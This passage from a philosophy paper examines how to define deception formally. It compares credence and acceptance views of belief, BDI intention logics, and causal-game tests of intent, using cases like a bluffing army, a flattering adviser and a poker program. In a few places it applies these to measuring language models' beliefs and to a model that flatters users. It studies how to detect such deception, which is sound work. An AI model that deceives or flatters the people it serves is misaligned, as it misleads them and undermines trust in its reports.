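The war game and the bribe differ in what the target would otherwise have learned. To test for intention, we already ask what the deceiver would have done if the target's decision had been certain. In the war game, a weak army would have retreated, and the target's credence that it was strong would have fallen from 0.9 to 0. In the bribe, the army would have kept its money, and the neighbour's credence would still have been 0.6. So a clause could treat both cases correctly by requiring that the deceiver's action leave the target with a higher credence in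 the falsehood than the target would otherwise have had. Such a clause needs the target's credence, which acceptance can't replace.

Many philosophers would deny that the neighbour has accepted anything false. Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* uses a stricter notion of acceptance, due to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. Accepting p, in this sense, means having a policy of including p among one's premises when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Merely acting as if p were true is not enough. The neighbour reasoned from the premise that the army was strong with probability 0.6, not from the premise that it was strong, so Cohen's notion gives the right result for the bribe. But the target in the war game may also have reasoned from probabilities, and then it has no false belief on Cohen's notion either.

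### A hundred sincere statements

Replacing belief with credence in BIC creates its own difficulties. Suppose an agent believes whatever it gives a credence of at least 0.95. A lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. A speaker tells a friend that ticket 1 will lose, then that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100. Her credence in each statement is 0.99, so she believes each one, and all of them are sincere.

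It is a theorem of BIC, however, that beliefs add up:

B<sub>a</sub> p ∧ B<sub>a</sub> q ↔ B<sub>a</sub>(p ∧ q)

Sakama and colleagues use it to prove that an agent who sincerely communicates p and sincerely communicates q also sincerely communicates p ∧ q. Applying this result ninety-nine times implies that the speaker sincerely communicates that all the tickets will lose, even though she is certain that one of them will win. Both results fail if belief is defined as a credence of at least 0.95.

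Her credence that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/100. For up to five tickets this is at least 0.95, so she believes the combined statement. From the sixth ticket to the ninety-fourth, she believes neither the combined statement nor its negation, so the statement counts as bullshit in BIC. From the ninety-fifth, she believes the combined statement is false, and if she also intends her friend to believe it, she is lying, even though each statement she made about a single ticket was sincere.

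Axiom K is responsible, because it makes agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Axiom D still holds, because the speaker never believes a contradiction, and her beliefs are inconsistent only when taken together.

Lotteries are unusual, but ordinary speech causes the same problem. Dellsén discusses a historian who has good reason to believe each claim in her book and equally good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. Suppose someone makes 22 independent statements and has a credence of 0.9 in each. Her credence that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, which is slightly more than 0.9. If 0.9 is enough for belief, she believes every statement and also believes that they are not all true. With the same threshold, she can even believe each of two independent statements without believing that both are true, since credences of 0.94 in each give a joint credence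 of only 0.88.

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes the clash as one between the threshold view and two principles that seem equally hard to deny. The first is that one may believe the conjunction of any two things one may believe, and the second is that one may not believe a contradiction. Which of them to give up is still disputed. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that conjunction is unreliable in uncertain reasoning, and partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. With credences, the loss is limited. If p and q each have a credence of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a credence of at least 1 − 2ε. A logic of lying could use this bound, but it would have to count the statements a speaker had combined.

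Mark Kaplan keeps the conjunction rule and denies that belief is a matter of confidence. Roughly, he holds that someone believes p if they would rather assert p than assert its negation or say nothing, if their only aim were to assert the truth. This account looks promising for a theory of sincere statements, but it implies that the historian must believe her book contains no mistakes. David Christensen showed that this has strange consequences. If she also believes that anyone who writes a book without mistakes will win a large prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car, then she should believe that she will soon be driving a sports car.

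Dellsén's solution is to apply the conjunction rule to acceptance in Cohen's sense, and only when someone is trying to explain something. The historian can then use all the claims in her book as premises without believing that they are all true. But reading BIC's operator B as "accepts" gives the wrong results for lying. A defence lawyer may accept her client's innocence for a trial while thinking that he is guilty. If B meant acceptance, she would be sincere when she told the jury that he was innocent.

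Acceptance, as Ward and colleagues define it, does not restore the theorem. Suppose the tickets cost $2 each and the winning ticket pays $100, so a ticket is worth $1 on average. A man decides not to buy any. For each ticket, he acts as though he knew it would lose, and he would have bought it if he had known it would win. So he believes of each ticket that it will lose. But he doesn't believe that they will all lose, because he already knows that one will win and still doesn't buy any.

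### Believing it false or not believing it true

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that p is false, while Carson's only requires that the deceiver not believe that p is true. Besides Michael and the bridge, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deception has a second case that favours Carson's version. A shy rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce puts a fake one there to make sure Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce seems to have deceived her, but Alyce can't tell which rabbit Evelyn is looking at, so she doesn't believe that Evelyn is wrong.

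The notion of belief determines how much the two versions differ. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent believes p false if its credence in p is 0.05 or less, and fails to believe p true if its credence is below 0.95. The two versions disagree between these limits, where nearly all credences lie. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.9 that a mole is harmless, tells the patient that it is, and turns out to be wrong. She meets Carson's condition, although most people would say she made a mistake.

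The table compares five agents who communicate a falsehood p. It covers only the condition on the deceiver's own belief. Michael has a credence of about 0.5 that the bridge is safe, and neither he nor the doctor would say p if they knew it was false.

| Agent | Believes p false (credence) | Does not believe p (credence) | Believes p false (acceptance) | Does not believe p (acceptance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
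| Deceiver in the betting game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak army that always defends | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Michael | No | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Salesperson who is sure of the kettle | No | No | No | Yes |

No column seems right for every agent. Carson's condition with credence covers Michael, as Carson wanted, but it also covers the doctor. The traditional condition with acceptance covers only the deceiver in the betting game, whose report depends on the number it sees.

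The choice also determines whether bullshit can count as deception. In BIC, a bullshitter believes neither p nor its negation, and this is the case on which the two versions disagree. On the traditional definition, bullshit is never deception. Sakama and colleagues count intentional bullshit as deception if it produces the belief, so in this respect they follow Carson.

With acceptance, what matters is whether the speaker would have said the same thing knowing that it was false. Michael acts as though he knew that the bridge was safe, and would not have called it safe if he had known it was dangerous, so he believes that it is safe and his statement is sincere. If he had been willing to call it safe regardless, he would have had no belief about it and would have been bullshitting. This is arguably closer to Frankfurt's idea than the formula in BIC, because Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent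 to the truth but may still have an opinion about it. But it also classifies liars as bullshitters if they would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, as the weak army would.

If both agents have credences, we can avoid choosing between the two versions by measuring how far above its own credence the deceiver intends to raise the target's. The difference is close to 1 for a liar who wants to convince someone completely, about 0.5 for Michael, and 0.1 for the doctor if she wants the patient to be certain. Bullshit then falls between lying and slight overstatement. This measure works less well for someone who has never considered the question, because having no credence is different from having a credence of 0.5.

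### Beliefs kept alive and beliefs prevented

Definitions also differ on what has to happen to the target. Many philosophers count helping to maintain a false belief as deception. Chisholm and Feehan do so if the target would have given up the belief "but for the act" of the deceiver. A weaker version requires only that the target would have been more likely to give it up without the act.

Anyone who measures belief by credence has to include such cases, because defending in the war game only keeps the target's credence from falling. A definition that required a new false belief, or an increase in credence, would therefore acquit the weak army. (If belief also requires a minimum credence, this can't be more than 0.9, or the target in the war game would not believe that the army is strong in the first place.)

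Whether preventing a true belief counts as deception is more controversial. Someone might hide a page of the newspaper so that a friend doesn't learn of an earthquake in a distant country, or distract a forgetful person until they permanently lose a memory. Mahon distinguishes ignorance from error and compares such cases to the clinic in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, which does not deceive its clients by erasing their memories of past relationships.

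This distinction is clear if belief is all or nothing, since believing a falsehood is different from having no belief. It is less clear with credences. Suppose the gardener has a credence of 0.5 that the householder will be at home, which is true. In one case, she hides a letter that would have raised it to 0.9. In another, there is no letter, and she packs a bag where he can see her, which lowers it to 0.1. In both cases his credence in the truth is 0.4 lower than it would have been. Packing the bag makes him wrong and hiding the letter leaves him undecided, but to say so we need to divide credences into belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, which brings back the threshold.

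With acceptance, the distinction can disappear. Suppose the gardener can only break in or stay away, and would break in if he knew the house was empty and stay away if he knew it wasn't. Whichever he does, he acts as he would if he knew one answer and not as he would if he knew the other, so he always has a belief about whether the house is empty. If he breaks in because he never saw the letter, hiding it has given him a false belief. If he is too nervous to break in, his belief is true, although his credence is the same.

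He can be ignorant again if we give him a third option that he would choose only when unsure, such as ringing the doorbell first. So under this notion of belief, whether hiding the letter leaves him mistaken or merely uninformed depends on what else he could have done that evening.

### Choosing between the notions

The best argument for acceptance is that people often act on things they don't believe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, and that acceptance is more than supposing or pretending. A bank might doubt a borrower's accounts but treat them as correct because it has to decide on a loan by Friday. If the accounts are forged, the forger has got what he wanted, but a definition based only on the staff's beliefs would not cover this case.

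But the bank reasons from the accounts, whereas the bribed neighbour does not reason from the army's strength. The argument therefore supports Cohen's notion of acceptance, not the behavioural test. Applying Cohen's notion to an artificial agent would require finding out what its premises were, and the behavioural test was meant to avoid such questions. Acceptance is also too weak on its own, because people can accept what they know to be false. If the lawyer's client has told her that he is guilty, she accepts a falsehood in court, but nobody has deceived her.

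Credence has the advantage that we can work out acceptance from it, since in a causal game the target's credences and payoffs together determine what it will do, and so what it accepts. We can't work out credence from acceptance. In the bribe case, one neighbour has a credence of 0.6 and takes the payment, another has a credence of 0.9 and gets no payment, and both stay at home. They would look the same in a model that recorded only acceptance. Credence also fits the way people talk about belief. As Dellsén points out, it would be odd to say that you believe something but have almost no confidence in it, or wouldn't bet on it at even odds.

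The argument for representation is that it makes beliefs causes of behaviour, which can exist before any behaviour shows them. The salesperson's confidence in the kettle and the weak army's knowledge that it is weak are then easy to explain. The entry on belief presents an opposing case, an alien called Rudolfo who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. But Rudolfo behaves like a believer in every part of his life, while an army in the war game makes one decision. His case suggests that a sufficiently rich pattern of behaviour may be enough for belief, but not that a single choice is.

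A representational account of belief is also compatible with credence. An internal state could represent that the army is strong and also carry a degree of confidence. Representationalists and interpretationists disagree about what makes it true that an agent has a certain credence, but either could use credence in a definition of deception.

One kind of evidence that would help settle the choice is people's judgments about cases designed to separate the notions. Abdulhai and colleagues asked people to rate how deceptive speakers were, and a similar study could include the open bribe and the salesperson with the faulty kettle. If most people said that the weak army in the war game deceived the target and that the army offering the bribe did not, this would count against acceptance and against measures based only on a change in credence.

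The other is whether researchers can measure the credences of artificial agents. In the bribe case this would be easy. The neighbour attacks when 3 − 4c is greater than the payment, so an observer who knew the payoffs could vary the payment and find the level at which the neighbour stopped attacking. If that payment were 0.6, the neighbour's credence would also be 0.6. With language models the payoffs are usually unknown, and Smith and colleagues add that an experiment meant to change what a model believes may only lead it to play a role. If these problems can't be solved, the acceptance test may be the only test researchers can apply. They should then expect it to count some open bribes and some honest mistakes as deception.

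## What the deceiver has to intend

The householder foresees that both the gardener and her neighbour will see the bag and think she has gone away. She deceives them both if foreseeing the false belief is enough, but only the gardener if a deceiver has to aim at it. One can even doubt that she aims at the gardener's belief, because what she needs is for him to break in.

### The patient and the dentist

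A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend to be hurt. Let f be "her tooth has been filled" and p "the treatment has hurt her". A logic of intention should then not contain this principle:

Intend f ∧ Bel(f → p) → Intend p

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, wanted their logic to let agents avoid intending everything they foresee. It has no basic operator for intention, which they define in terms of belief, action, time and preference. An agent prefers φ if φ is true at every world it has chosen, and it can choose only among worlds compatible with its beliefs. Logicians call this constraint realism. It implies that agents prefer whatever they believe:

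Bel φ → Pref φ

The agent need not like φ, but it cannot choose a future without it. Write Fφ for "φ will be true at some point", Gφ for "φ will always be true", and φ U ψ for "φ stays true until ψ is". In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, the definitions build on one another:

1. AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ. The agent has φ as an *achievement goal* if it prefers that φ will be true and believes that φ is not true yet.
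2. PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ)). The goal is *persistent* if the agent keeps it until it believes that φ is true or never will be.
3. Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F∃α Happ<sub>α</sub> φ. The agent *intends* φ if it also believes that an action α of its own will make φ true.

Under the first definition, being hurt is one of the patient's goals. She believes she can't have the filling without the pain, so this is true at every world compatible with her beliefs, and therefore at every world she has chosen. She has the filling at all the chosen worlds, so she is hurt at all of them. She also believes the treatment has not hurt her yet.

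Persistence is supposed to prevent the next step. Suppose she learns in the waiting room that an injection will numb the tooth. She then drops the goal of being hurt without believing either that she had been hurt or that she never would be. The goal was not persistent, so she never intended the pain.

But suppose nobody mentions an injection, and she stays certain of the pain until the drill starts. Then she keeps the goal until she has been hurt, which makes it persistent. She also believes that sitting through the treatment will cause the pain, so by the third definition she intends it. Whether she intends the pain therefore depends on what she hears later, and it should not. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) criticizes the solution for relying on the possibility that the agent will change her mind, when it should follow from what intentions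 are.

### Loosening the tie between belief and intention

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, on a par with belief and goals. Their worlds are trees whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Each world compatible with the agent's beliefs must have a goal world that contains some of its branches, and each goal world must have an intention world that contains some of the goal world's branches. But there can be other goal and intention worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible.

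One of these can be a world where the filling doesn't hurt. The patient is sure that hers will hurt, but the painless world is compatible with what she intends because it would give her everything she came for. She therefore does not intend the pain, even if she always firmly believes it will happen. She can still plan for it, for example by packing a strong painkiller.

Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, compares three constraints of this kind, with intention as an operator of its own:

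| Constraint | Relation between the worlds | Consequence | Must the patient intend the pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every intended world is compatible with the agent's beliefs | Bel φ → Intend φ | Yes |
| Strong realism | Every world compatible with the agent's beliefs has an intended counterpart | Intend φ → Bel φ | No |
| Weak realism | At least one intended world is compatible with the agent's beliefs | Intend φ → ¬Bel ¬φ | No |

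(The formulas leave out time, so Bel φ in the second row means that the agent believes φ is achievable.) To show what is wrong with realism, Fasli gives the example of an agent that bombs a weapons factory, believing that this will kill the children in a nearby school. Realism implies that the agent intends to kill them.

Strong realism, Rao and Georgeff's constraint, has a drawback. Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that it is irrational to intend something while believing one won't do it, but it can be rational to intend something without believing one will. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) conclude that Cohen and Levesque model some aspects of the thesis faithfully but do not solve all the side-effect problems. Rao and Georgeff judge that their own first logic solves all of those problems but captures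 only a weak form of the thesis.

Deceivers need the stronger form, because they often don't know whether the target can be deceived. Suppose the householder thinks the gardener may have gone abroad for the week, in which case nothing she does will catch him. Under strong realism, she can't intend to catch him, because she isn't sure she has a way to do it. Under weak realism she can, as long as she doesn't think it impossible. Fasli reports that weak realism also satisfies every version of the asymmetry thesis on the standard list, so it looks like the best of the three for a theory of deception.

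Su and colleagues, whose work Meyer and colleagues describe, remove the side-effect principle differently, by replacing the arrows between worlds with a more permissive structure. An agent can then prefer "φ and ψ" without preferring φ. This would be a problem for modelling deception, because a swindler could intend that his victim trust him and sign the contract without intending that she trust him.

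All the successful repairs also have a problem with means. With c for "the householder catches the thief" and e for "he thinks the house is empty", her attitudes are

Intend c ∧ Bel(c → e)

which has the same form as the patient's attitudes to the filling and the pain. A logic that lets the patient not intend the pain will also let the householder not intend the gardener's false belief. But the belief is a means to her end, and Bratman's requirement on means says that she should intend it. The arrow in "c → e" expresses only that c is not true without e, so the formula can't show whether e helps to bring c about or merely comes with it.

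Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, try to explain the difference between intending and foreseeing an outcome by making intention sensitive to a question. On their theory, rational agents have to intend the means to their ends, but not all the consequences they foresee. Ward and colleagues' causal definition draws the distinction by testing what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Both accounts need more than belief, intention and a conditional.

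### What BIC leaves open

Sakama and colleagues give BIC no realism constraint. In BIC, no belief leads to an intention, except beliefs about what the agent intends or communicates. The logic therefore avoids the side-effect problem, but it also allows some surprising speakers.

Suppose an adviser tells a client that his business plan is sound, although she thinks the figures are wrong. She wants him to like her, and she is certain that he will believe her. In a BIC model, her belief arrow can lead to the actual world, where he likes her and believes the plan is sound, while her intention arrow leads to a world where he likes her but does not believe the plan is sound. This model meets all the conditions on the arrows. She has communicated something she believes false, knowing that he will believe it, but she has not lied, because she does not intend him to believe it (I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub>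 p is false).

If her intention arrow led instead to a world where he believes her, she would be lying. Both models satisfy the axioms, so whoever applies the logic has to decide which one describes her.

Adding a realism constraint does not help. With the axiom B<sub>a</sub> φ → I<sub>a</sub> φ, a speaker intends every belief she expects to produce, so every speaker who says something she thinks false and expects to be believed is a liar. Weak realism is too restrictive, because it would not allow a speaker to intend what she believes to be false. Before a lie, she usually thinks that the hearer does not believe p, so she could not intend him to believe it. BIC describes a single moment, so it can't distinguish a hearer who does not believe p yet from one who never will.

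### An adviser who wants to be liked

We can use the causal definition of intention to decide the adviser's case if we know what she values. Suppose she gains 5 if the client likes her and loses 1 if he launches a doomed business. If she calls the plan sound, he likes her and launches, so she gets 4. If she points out the mistakes, he is annoyed and doesn't launch, so she gets 0. He likes people who admire his work, so whether he likes her depends on what he thinks her opinion is.

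- If he were certain to like her anyway, pointing out the mistakes would be worth 5. She therefore intends him to like her.
- If he were certain to think that she admired the plan, he would like her and launch, so honesty would be worth 4, as much as flattery. She therefore intends this belief too.
- If he were certain to think the plan sound but knew that she disagreed, he would launch and still be annoyed, so honesty would be worth −1. She therefore does not intend him to think the plan sound.

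So the flatterer does aim at a false belief, but one about herself, not about the plan. This fits BIC's lie about truthfulness, the kind the crime boss told. It also fits the "direct lie", a category from Pan and colleagues that Sakama and colleagues discuss. In a direct lie, the speaker intends the hearer to think an insincere utterance is sincere, whether or not the hearer believes what it says.

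For every false belief to be a side effect, she has to be sincere. Suppose she praises the plan's writing, which she does admire, and doesn't mention the figures. The client likes her for it. She foresees that he will take the praise as approval of the whole plan and launch the business, and she would rather he didn't.

She has not lied, and in BIC she has not told a half-truth either, because a half-truth requires the speaker to intend the false conclusion. She is not deceiving him by Thormann's definition either, since she has no desire-like state aimed at his mistake. Firozabadi and colleagues require only that she believe something to be false and cause him to believe it, so by their definition she deceives him. Sakama and Caminada also allow this verdict, because they treat intended deception as a further case.

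### Whether foreseeing the false belief is enough

One argument for calling her a deceiver starts from how people make decisions. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. A fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect of its action without intending it.
2. If a fully rational agent considers an important side effect while deliberating, and then decides to act, it decides to bring about the side effect as well.
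3. An agent intends whatever it decides to do.

Rozeboom defends the second claim with a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview and treats his child's being left at school as something he predicts, not something he decides. Rozeboom argues that the father hasn't really settled what to do. He was undecided because he wasn't willing to accept the drawbacks of either option, and believing that a drawback will occur is not the same as being willing to accept it. If it were, someone who discovered a serious drawback after deciding would have no reason to reconsider, because in coming to believe in it they would already have become willing to accept it.

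If this is right, an adviser who weighs the client's mistake against his approval and then goes ahead has decided to mislead him and, given the third claim, also intends to. Hector-Neri Castañeda likewise held that what an agent deliberately tolerates is part of its intention, though Rozeboom suspects he was thinking more of what people do intentionally than of what they intend.

Most of the philosophers in this debate avoid the conclusion. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reject the second claim. Harman thinks decisions should contain only an end and the means to it, because agents have limited mental resources and can keep track of side effects in their beliefs. Bratman and Rozeboom reject the third claim. A decision closes the deliberation before it, while an intention guides what the agent does next, so a decision can include costs that the intention leaves out.

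But Rozeboom agrees that we do *intentionally* whatever we deliberately tolerate. On this view, the adviser misleads the client intentionally without intending to mislead him. On the traditional definition, a deceiver "intentionally causes" a false belief, so the adviser qualifies, but not in BIC or Thormann's framework, which both formalise the narrower of two readings of the definition by requiring the deceiver to have an aim.

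If the wider reading depends on deliberation, an adviser who worries about her client's mistake but praises him anyway would deceive him. An adviser who foresees the same mistake but doesn't consider it when deciding what to say would not, although she seems no better. The everyday use of "intentionally" doesn't help either, because people call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. Whether the adviser deceived her client might then depend on whether she expected his mistake to cost him money.

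Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, proposes that to intend something is always to intend it rather than an alternative. It can seem wrong to say that someone intends a known side effect, but acceptable to say that they intend it rather than something else. For example, one might deny that the adviser intends to mislead the client but accept that she intends to mislead him rather than annoy him. The causal definition also compares an action with alternatives, but under it she doesn't intend to mislead him whichever alternative is used, because his mistake never makes her better off. On Peet's proposal, she would therefore have an intention that she lacks under the causal definition.

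The main argument against the wider reading is that honest speakers often foresee misunderstandings. A lecturer with three hundred students knows that some will leave with a new false belief. A doctor who accurately describes a small risk may know that an anxious patient will overestimate it. If foreseeing a false belief were enough for deception, both would be deceivers, and they could avoid it only by saying nothing.

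An agent that intends someone to hold a false belief may also act differently later from one that only foresees it. Rao and Georgeff describe a "single-minded" agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or can no longer succeed. If the client's brother starts going through the figures, a single-minded adviser who intended the client to think them correct will look for a way to stop him. The adviser who only wanted to be liked has no reason to interfere. Predicting what a flattering person or language model will do next therefore requires knowing whether it intended the false belief or only foresaw it.

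A compromise would be to apply different standards to what a speaker asserts and what she merely lets someone conclude. If the adviser says that the plan is sound, believes that it isn't, and is sure that the client will believe her, she seems to have deceived him about it, because he took her word, even though his belief was of no use to her. If she only praises the writing, the definition should also require that she aim to make him believe the plan is sound. On this view, the householder doesn't deceive her neighbour, which also seems right. The definition would then need a notion of assertion. BIC has an operator for communication that could serve as a starting point, but in a causal game, telling someone that the house will be empty and packing a bag in front of him are both just values of a decision variable.

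### Beliefs that lead to no decision

The modal-logic definition and Thormann's both require the deceiver to intend to affect what the target believes. The causal-game definition that Sahbane and colleagues use requires the deceiver to intend the target's decision instead, which is almost unavoidable because a causal game has no variables for beliefs. This difference doesn't matter in the war game, where the army cares about the target's belief only because it prevents an attack.

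The causal-game definition requires the deceiver to intend a decision by the target, which matters when the target has nothing to decide. Suppose a dying novelist asks her brother whether a publisher has accepted her last book. It hasn't, but he tells her it has, and she dies happy an hour later. He has surely deceived her, but this isn't deception under the causal-game definition because there is no decision of hers for him to intend. She doesn't have a false belief under that definition either, since an agent believes only propositions that affect what it does.

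In other cases the target does make a decision, but the deceiver would have preferred a different one. A man hides an illness from his wife to spare her the worry, and because she thinks he is well, she books a walking holiday. Suppose her peace of mind is worth 10 to him and the holiday is worth −2. Hiding the illness is then worth 8, and telling her, after which she would worry and not book, is worth 0. If she were certain to book anyway, telling her would be worth −2, which is still less than 8, so he does not intend her to book. The definition therefore excludes him, although her decision depends on a falsehood he told her.

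The definition can also include false beliefs that the deceiver regrets. Suppose the client whose writing the adviser praised now has three options: keep the adviser and launch the business, keep her and redo the figures, or dismiss her. After her praise, he keeps her and launches. He would have redone the figures if he had known they were wrong, so he has a false belief about them. Keeping her on is worth 5 to her and the launch is still worth −1, so the praise is worth 4. If she pointed out the mistakes, he would dismiss her, which is worth 0. But if he were certain to keep her and launch whatever she said, pointing them out would also be worth 4. She therefore intends his decision, and since she doesn't believe the figures are right, she has deceived him about them.

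Now suppose we use two decision variables, one for whether the client keeps his adviser and one for whether he launches. She intends him to keep her, because if that were certain, honesty would be worth 5. She does not intend him to launch, because if launching alone were certain, honesty would be worth −1. He would keep her whether or not the figures were right, so that decision involves no false belief about them. In this model, then, she has not deceived him, even though nothing about either of them has changed from the first model.

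### Aims that are hard to write as beliefs

BIC, by contrast, can express any belief but has no operator for decisions. Sakama and colleagues write their lying salesperson's objective as I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> buy, so she intends the customer to *believe* that he will buy the product. Presumably she would be satisfied if he bought it without having that belief. Writing I<sub>a</sub> buy instead would require changing the definition of a lie with an objective, because the objective in that definition is always something the target believes.

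Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention also fits decisions poorly. It requires the agent to believe that its own action will make φ true, but the break-in is the gardener's action, not the householder's. Sadek and Bretier, whose variants Meyer and colleagues survey, weaken this condition so that an agent can intend something that its action leads another agent to do. They made this change to model cooperation, but modelling deception requires it too.

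Aiming at a belief can be a problem in these logics too. By the first of the three definitions, agents intend only what they believe is not yet true. If the gardener already thinks the householder is leaving and she packs to keep him thinking so, she can't intend that he think it. (One could restate her aim as his still thinking so at nine o'clock, which has not happened yet.)

Herzig and Longin define an achievement goal differently, as a goal to come to *believe* that φ is true. They argue that an agent has to be able to drop a goal it has achieved, and can do so only if it believes it has achieved it. In a variant of a well-known puzzle about generals and messengers, a general who is sure he will never learn whether his message arrived can't have its arrival as a goal. By the same reasoning, a man who forges a diary to be opened after his death can't have the goal of deceiving its readers.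 Such forgers are easy to imagine, so a definition of deception should not use this notion of a goal.

### Giving the target a belief variable

The natural repair for causal games is to add a variable for the target's credence in p, with an arrow to it from whatever the target observes and an arrow from it to the target's decision. If the deceiver cares about the belief for its own sake, another arrow goes from the credence to the deceiver's utility. The first clause of the definition can then require that the deceiver intend the target to have a high credence in p, and the clause about the target's false belief can use the same variable.

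This gives the right results for the cases above. The novelist's brother wants her to believe that the publisher has accepted her book, and if she were certain to believe it anyway, he would have no reason to lie. If the sick man's wife were certain to think he was well, telling her the truth would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, the same as hiding the illness, so he intends her belief. The adviser who praises the writing does not intend the client's credence in the figures to be high, no matter how many decision variables he has.

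A less drastic repair would give the novelist a decision, such as a bet on whether the publisher has accepted the book. Her bet would show that she has a false belief, but her brother doesn't care how she bets. He would still tell her the lie even if she were certain to bet on acceptance while privately expecting a rejection. He therefore doesn't intend the bet, and the first clause still fails.

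Using a credence variable creates its own problem, as the war game shows. The weak army defends to keep the target's credence that it is strong at 0.9. To test whether the army intends this, we fix the credence at 0.9 when the army is weak and calculate the honest policy's value. In the original game, the target attacks because it sees the army retreat. If we leave that information link in place, the target attacks whatever its credence, the honest policy is still worth only 2.8, and the army does not count as intending the credence, although it does. We have to remove the link so that what the target sees can affect its decision only through its credence. The target then does not attack, the honest policy is worth 3.0, and the army counts as intending the credence.

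Removing the link is harmless here because the target needs to know only about the army's strength. Usually an observation gives information about many things. A customer who hears a sales pitch learns about the price, the delivery date and the salesperson's manners as well as the product's quality, and all of these may affect what he does. If the pitch can affect his decision only through his beliefs, the model needs a variable for each relevant belief, or one for his whole state of mind. A lie about truthfulness needs a further variable for what the target thinks the deceiver believes, whereas modal logic can express this with another operator.

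The modeller also has to specify how the target's credence depends on what the target sees. In the war game, the credence follows from the odds and the army's policy by the rules of probability. A real target may reason badly, and the model then needs a rule for how that target forms beliefs, which a behavioural definition of belief does not require.

The variable must also be in the deceiver's own model, because that model determines its intentions. The poker program that tracks only whether opponents fold has no variable for their beliefs. An observer can add one to the diagram, but the program still does not raise in order to change those beliefs. Its bluffs therefore count as deception if the deceiver must intend to influence a decision, but not if it must intend to influence a belief.

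## Whether behaviour can show what an agent believes and intends

An observer can infer from an agent's choices how much weight each possible state of the world has in its decisions. That weight is the agent's credence in the state multiplied by what the agent has at stake there, and choices alone don't show the two factors separately.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two states and values a dollar at 1 in both. A second agent has credences of 0.8 and 0.2, but values a dollar at 0.625 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5, the two agents would accept and refuse exactly the same bets. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the general method. A credence μ in one state can be replaced with any other credence μ′ between 0 and 1, and every option keeps the same expected utility if the agent's utilities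 are multiplied by μ/μ′ in that state and by (1 − μ)/(1 − μ′) in the other. Even a complete record of the agent's choices would therefore not show which credence it had.

This can make an honest mistake indistinguishable from a lie. Suppose a surveyor tells a buyer that a roof is sound, and it leaks. Perhaps she had a credence of 0.8 that it was sound and cared equally about being right in either case. Or perhaps her credence was only 0.2, but being right about a sound roof was worth 4 to her and being right about a leaking one only 0.25, because she would lose her job for spoiling a good sale and hardly anyone complains about a missed leak. On both readings, credence times value is 0.8 for a sound roof and 0.2 for a leaking one. Yet she was simply wrong on the first reading, while on the second she said something she thought was probably false so that the buyer would believe it. Her bets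 on the roof won't distinguish the two readings either if everything she values scales between the two states in the same way.

An agent's choices can look consistent even when money is worth more to it in some states of the world than in others. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If he would enjoy money only half as much without her, he bets as though her chance were two in three. If nothing would matter to him without her, he bets as though she were certain to survive. Both betting patterns satisfy every axiom of the classic theory of how choices reveal probabilities, which is due to Leonard Savage. Savage gets a unique probability only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. In a letter to Robert Aumann, he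 called the problem serious but said he was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

### Separating belief from stakes

One solution is to ask about something in which the agent has no stake. Tsakas (2022), *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who privately believes her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. She would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. But suppose he joins a trial in which he is equally likely to get a drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he got, so her bets on which one he got are reliable.

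If she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 40 per cent, she will bet as though the chance that he took the placebo is 20 per cent if he recovers and 60 per cent if he doesn't. These figures average to the known 50 per cent chance of placebo only if she gives recovery an overall chance of 25 per cent. Her credence that he would recover on the placebo is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10 per cent.

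One extra choice can at least show whether a reported probability is too high or too low. In Tsakas's example, a Democrat reports how likely her candidate is to win, for a prize that depends on her accuracy. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, either she gets the prize and the campaign gets a donation, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. If she prefers the first toss, the prize is worth more to her when her candidate wins, and the probability she reported was too high.

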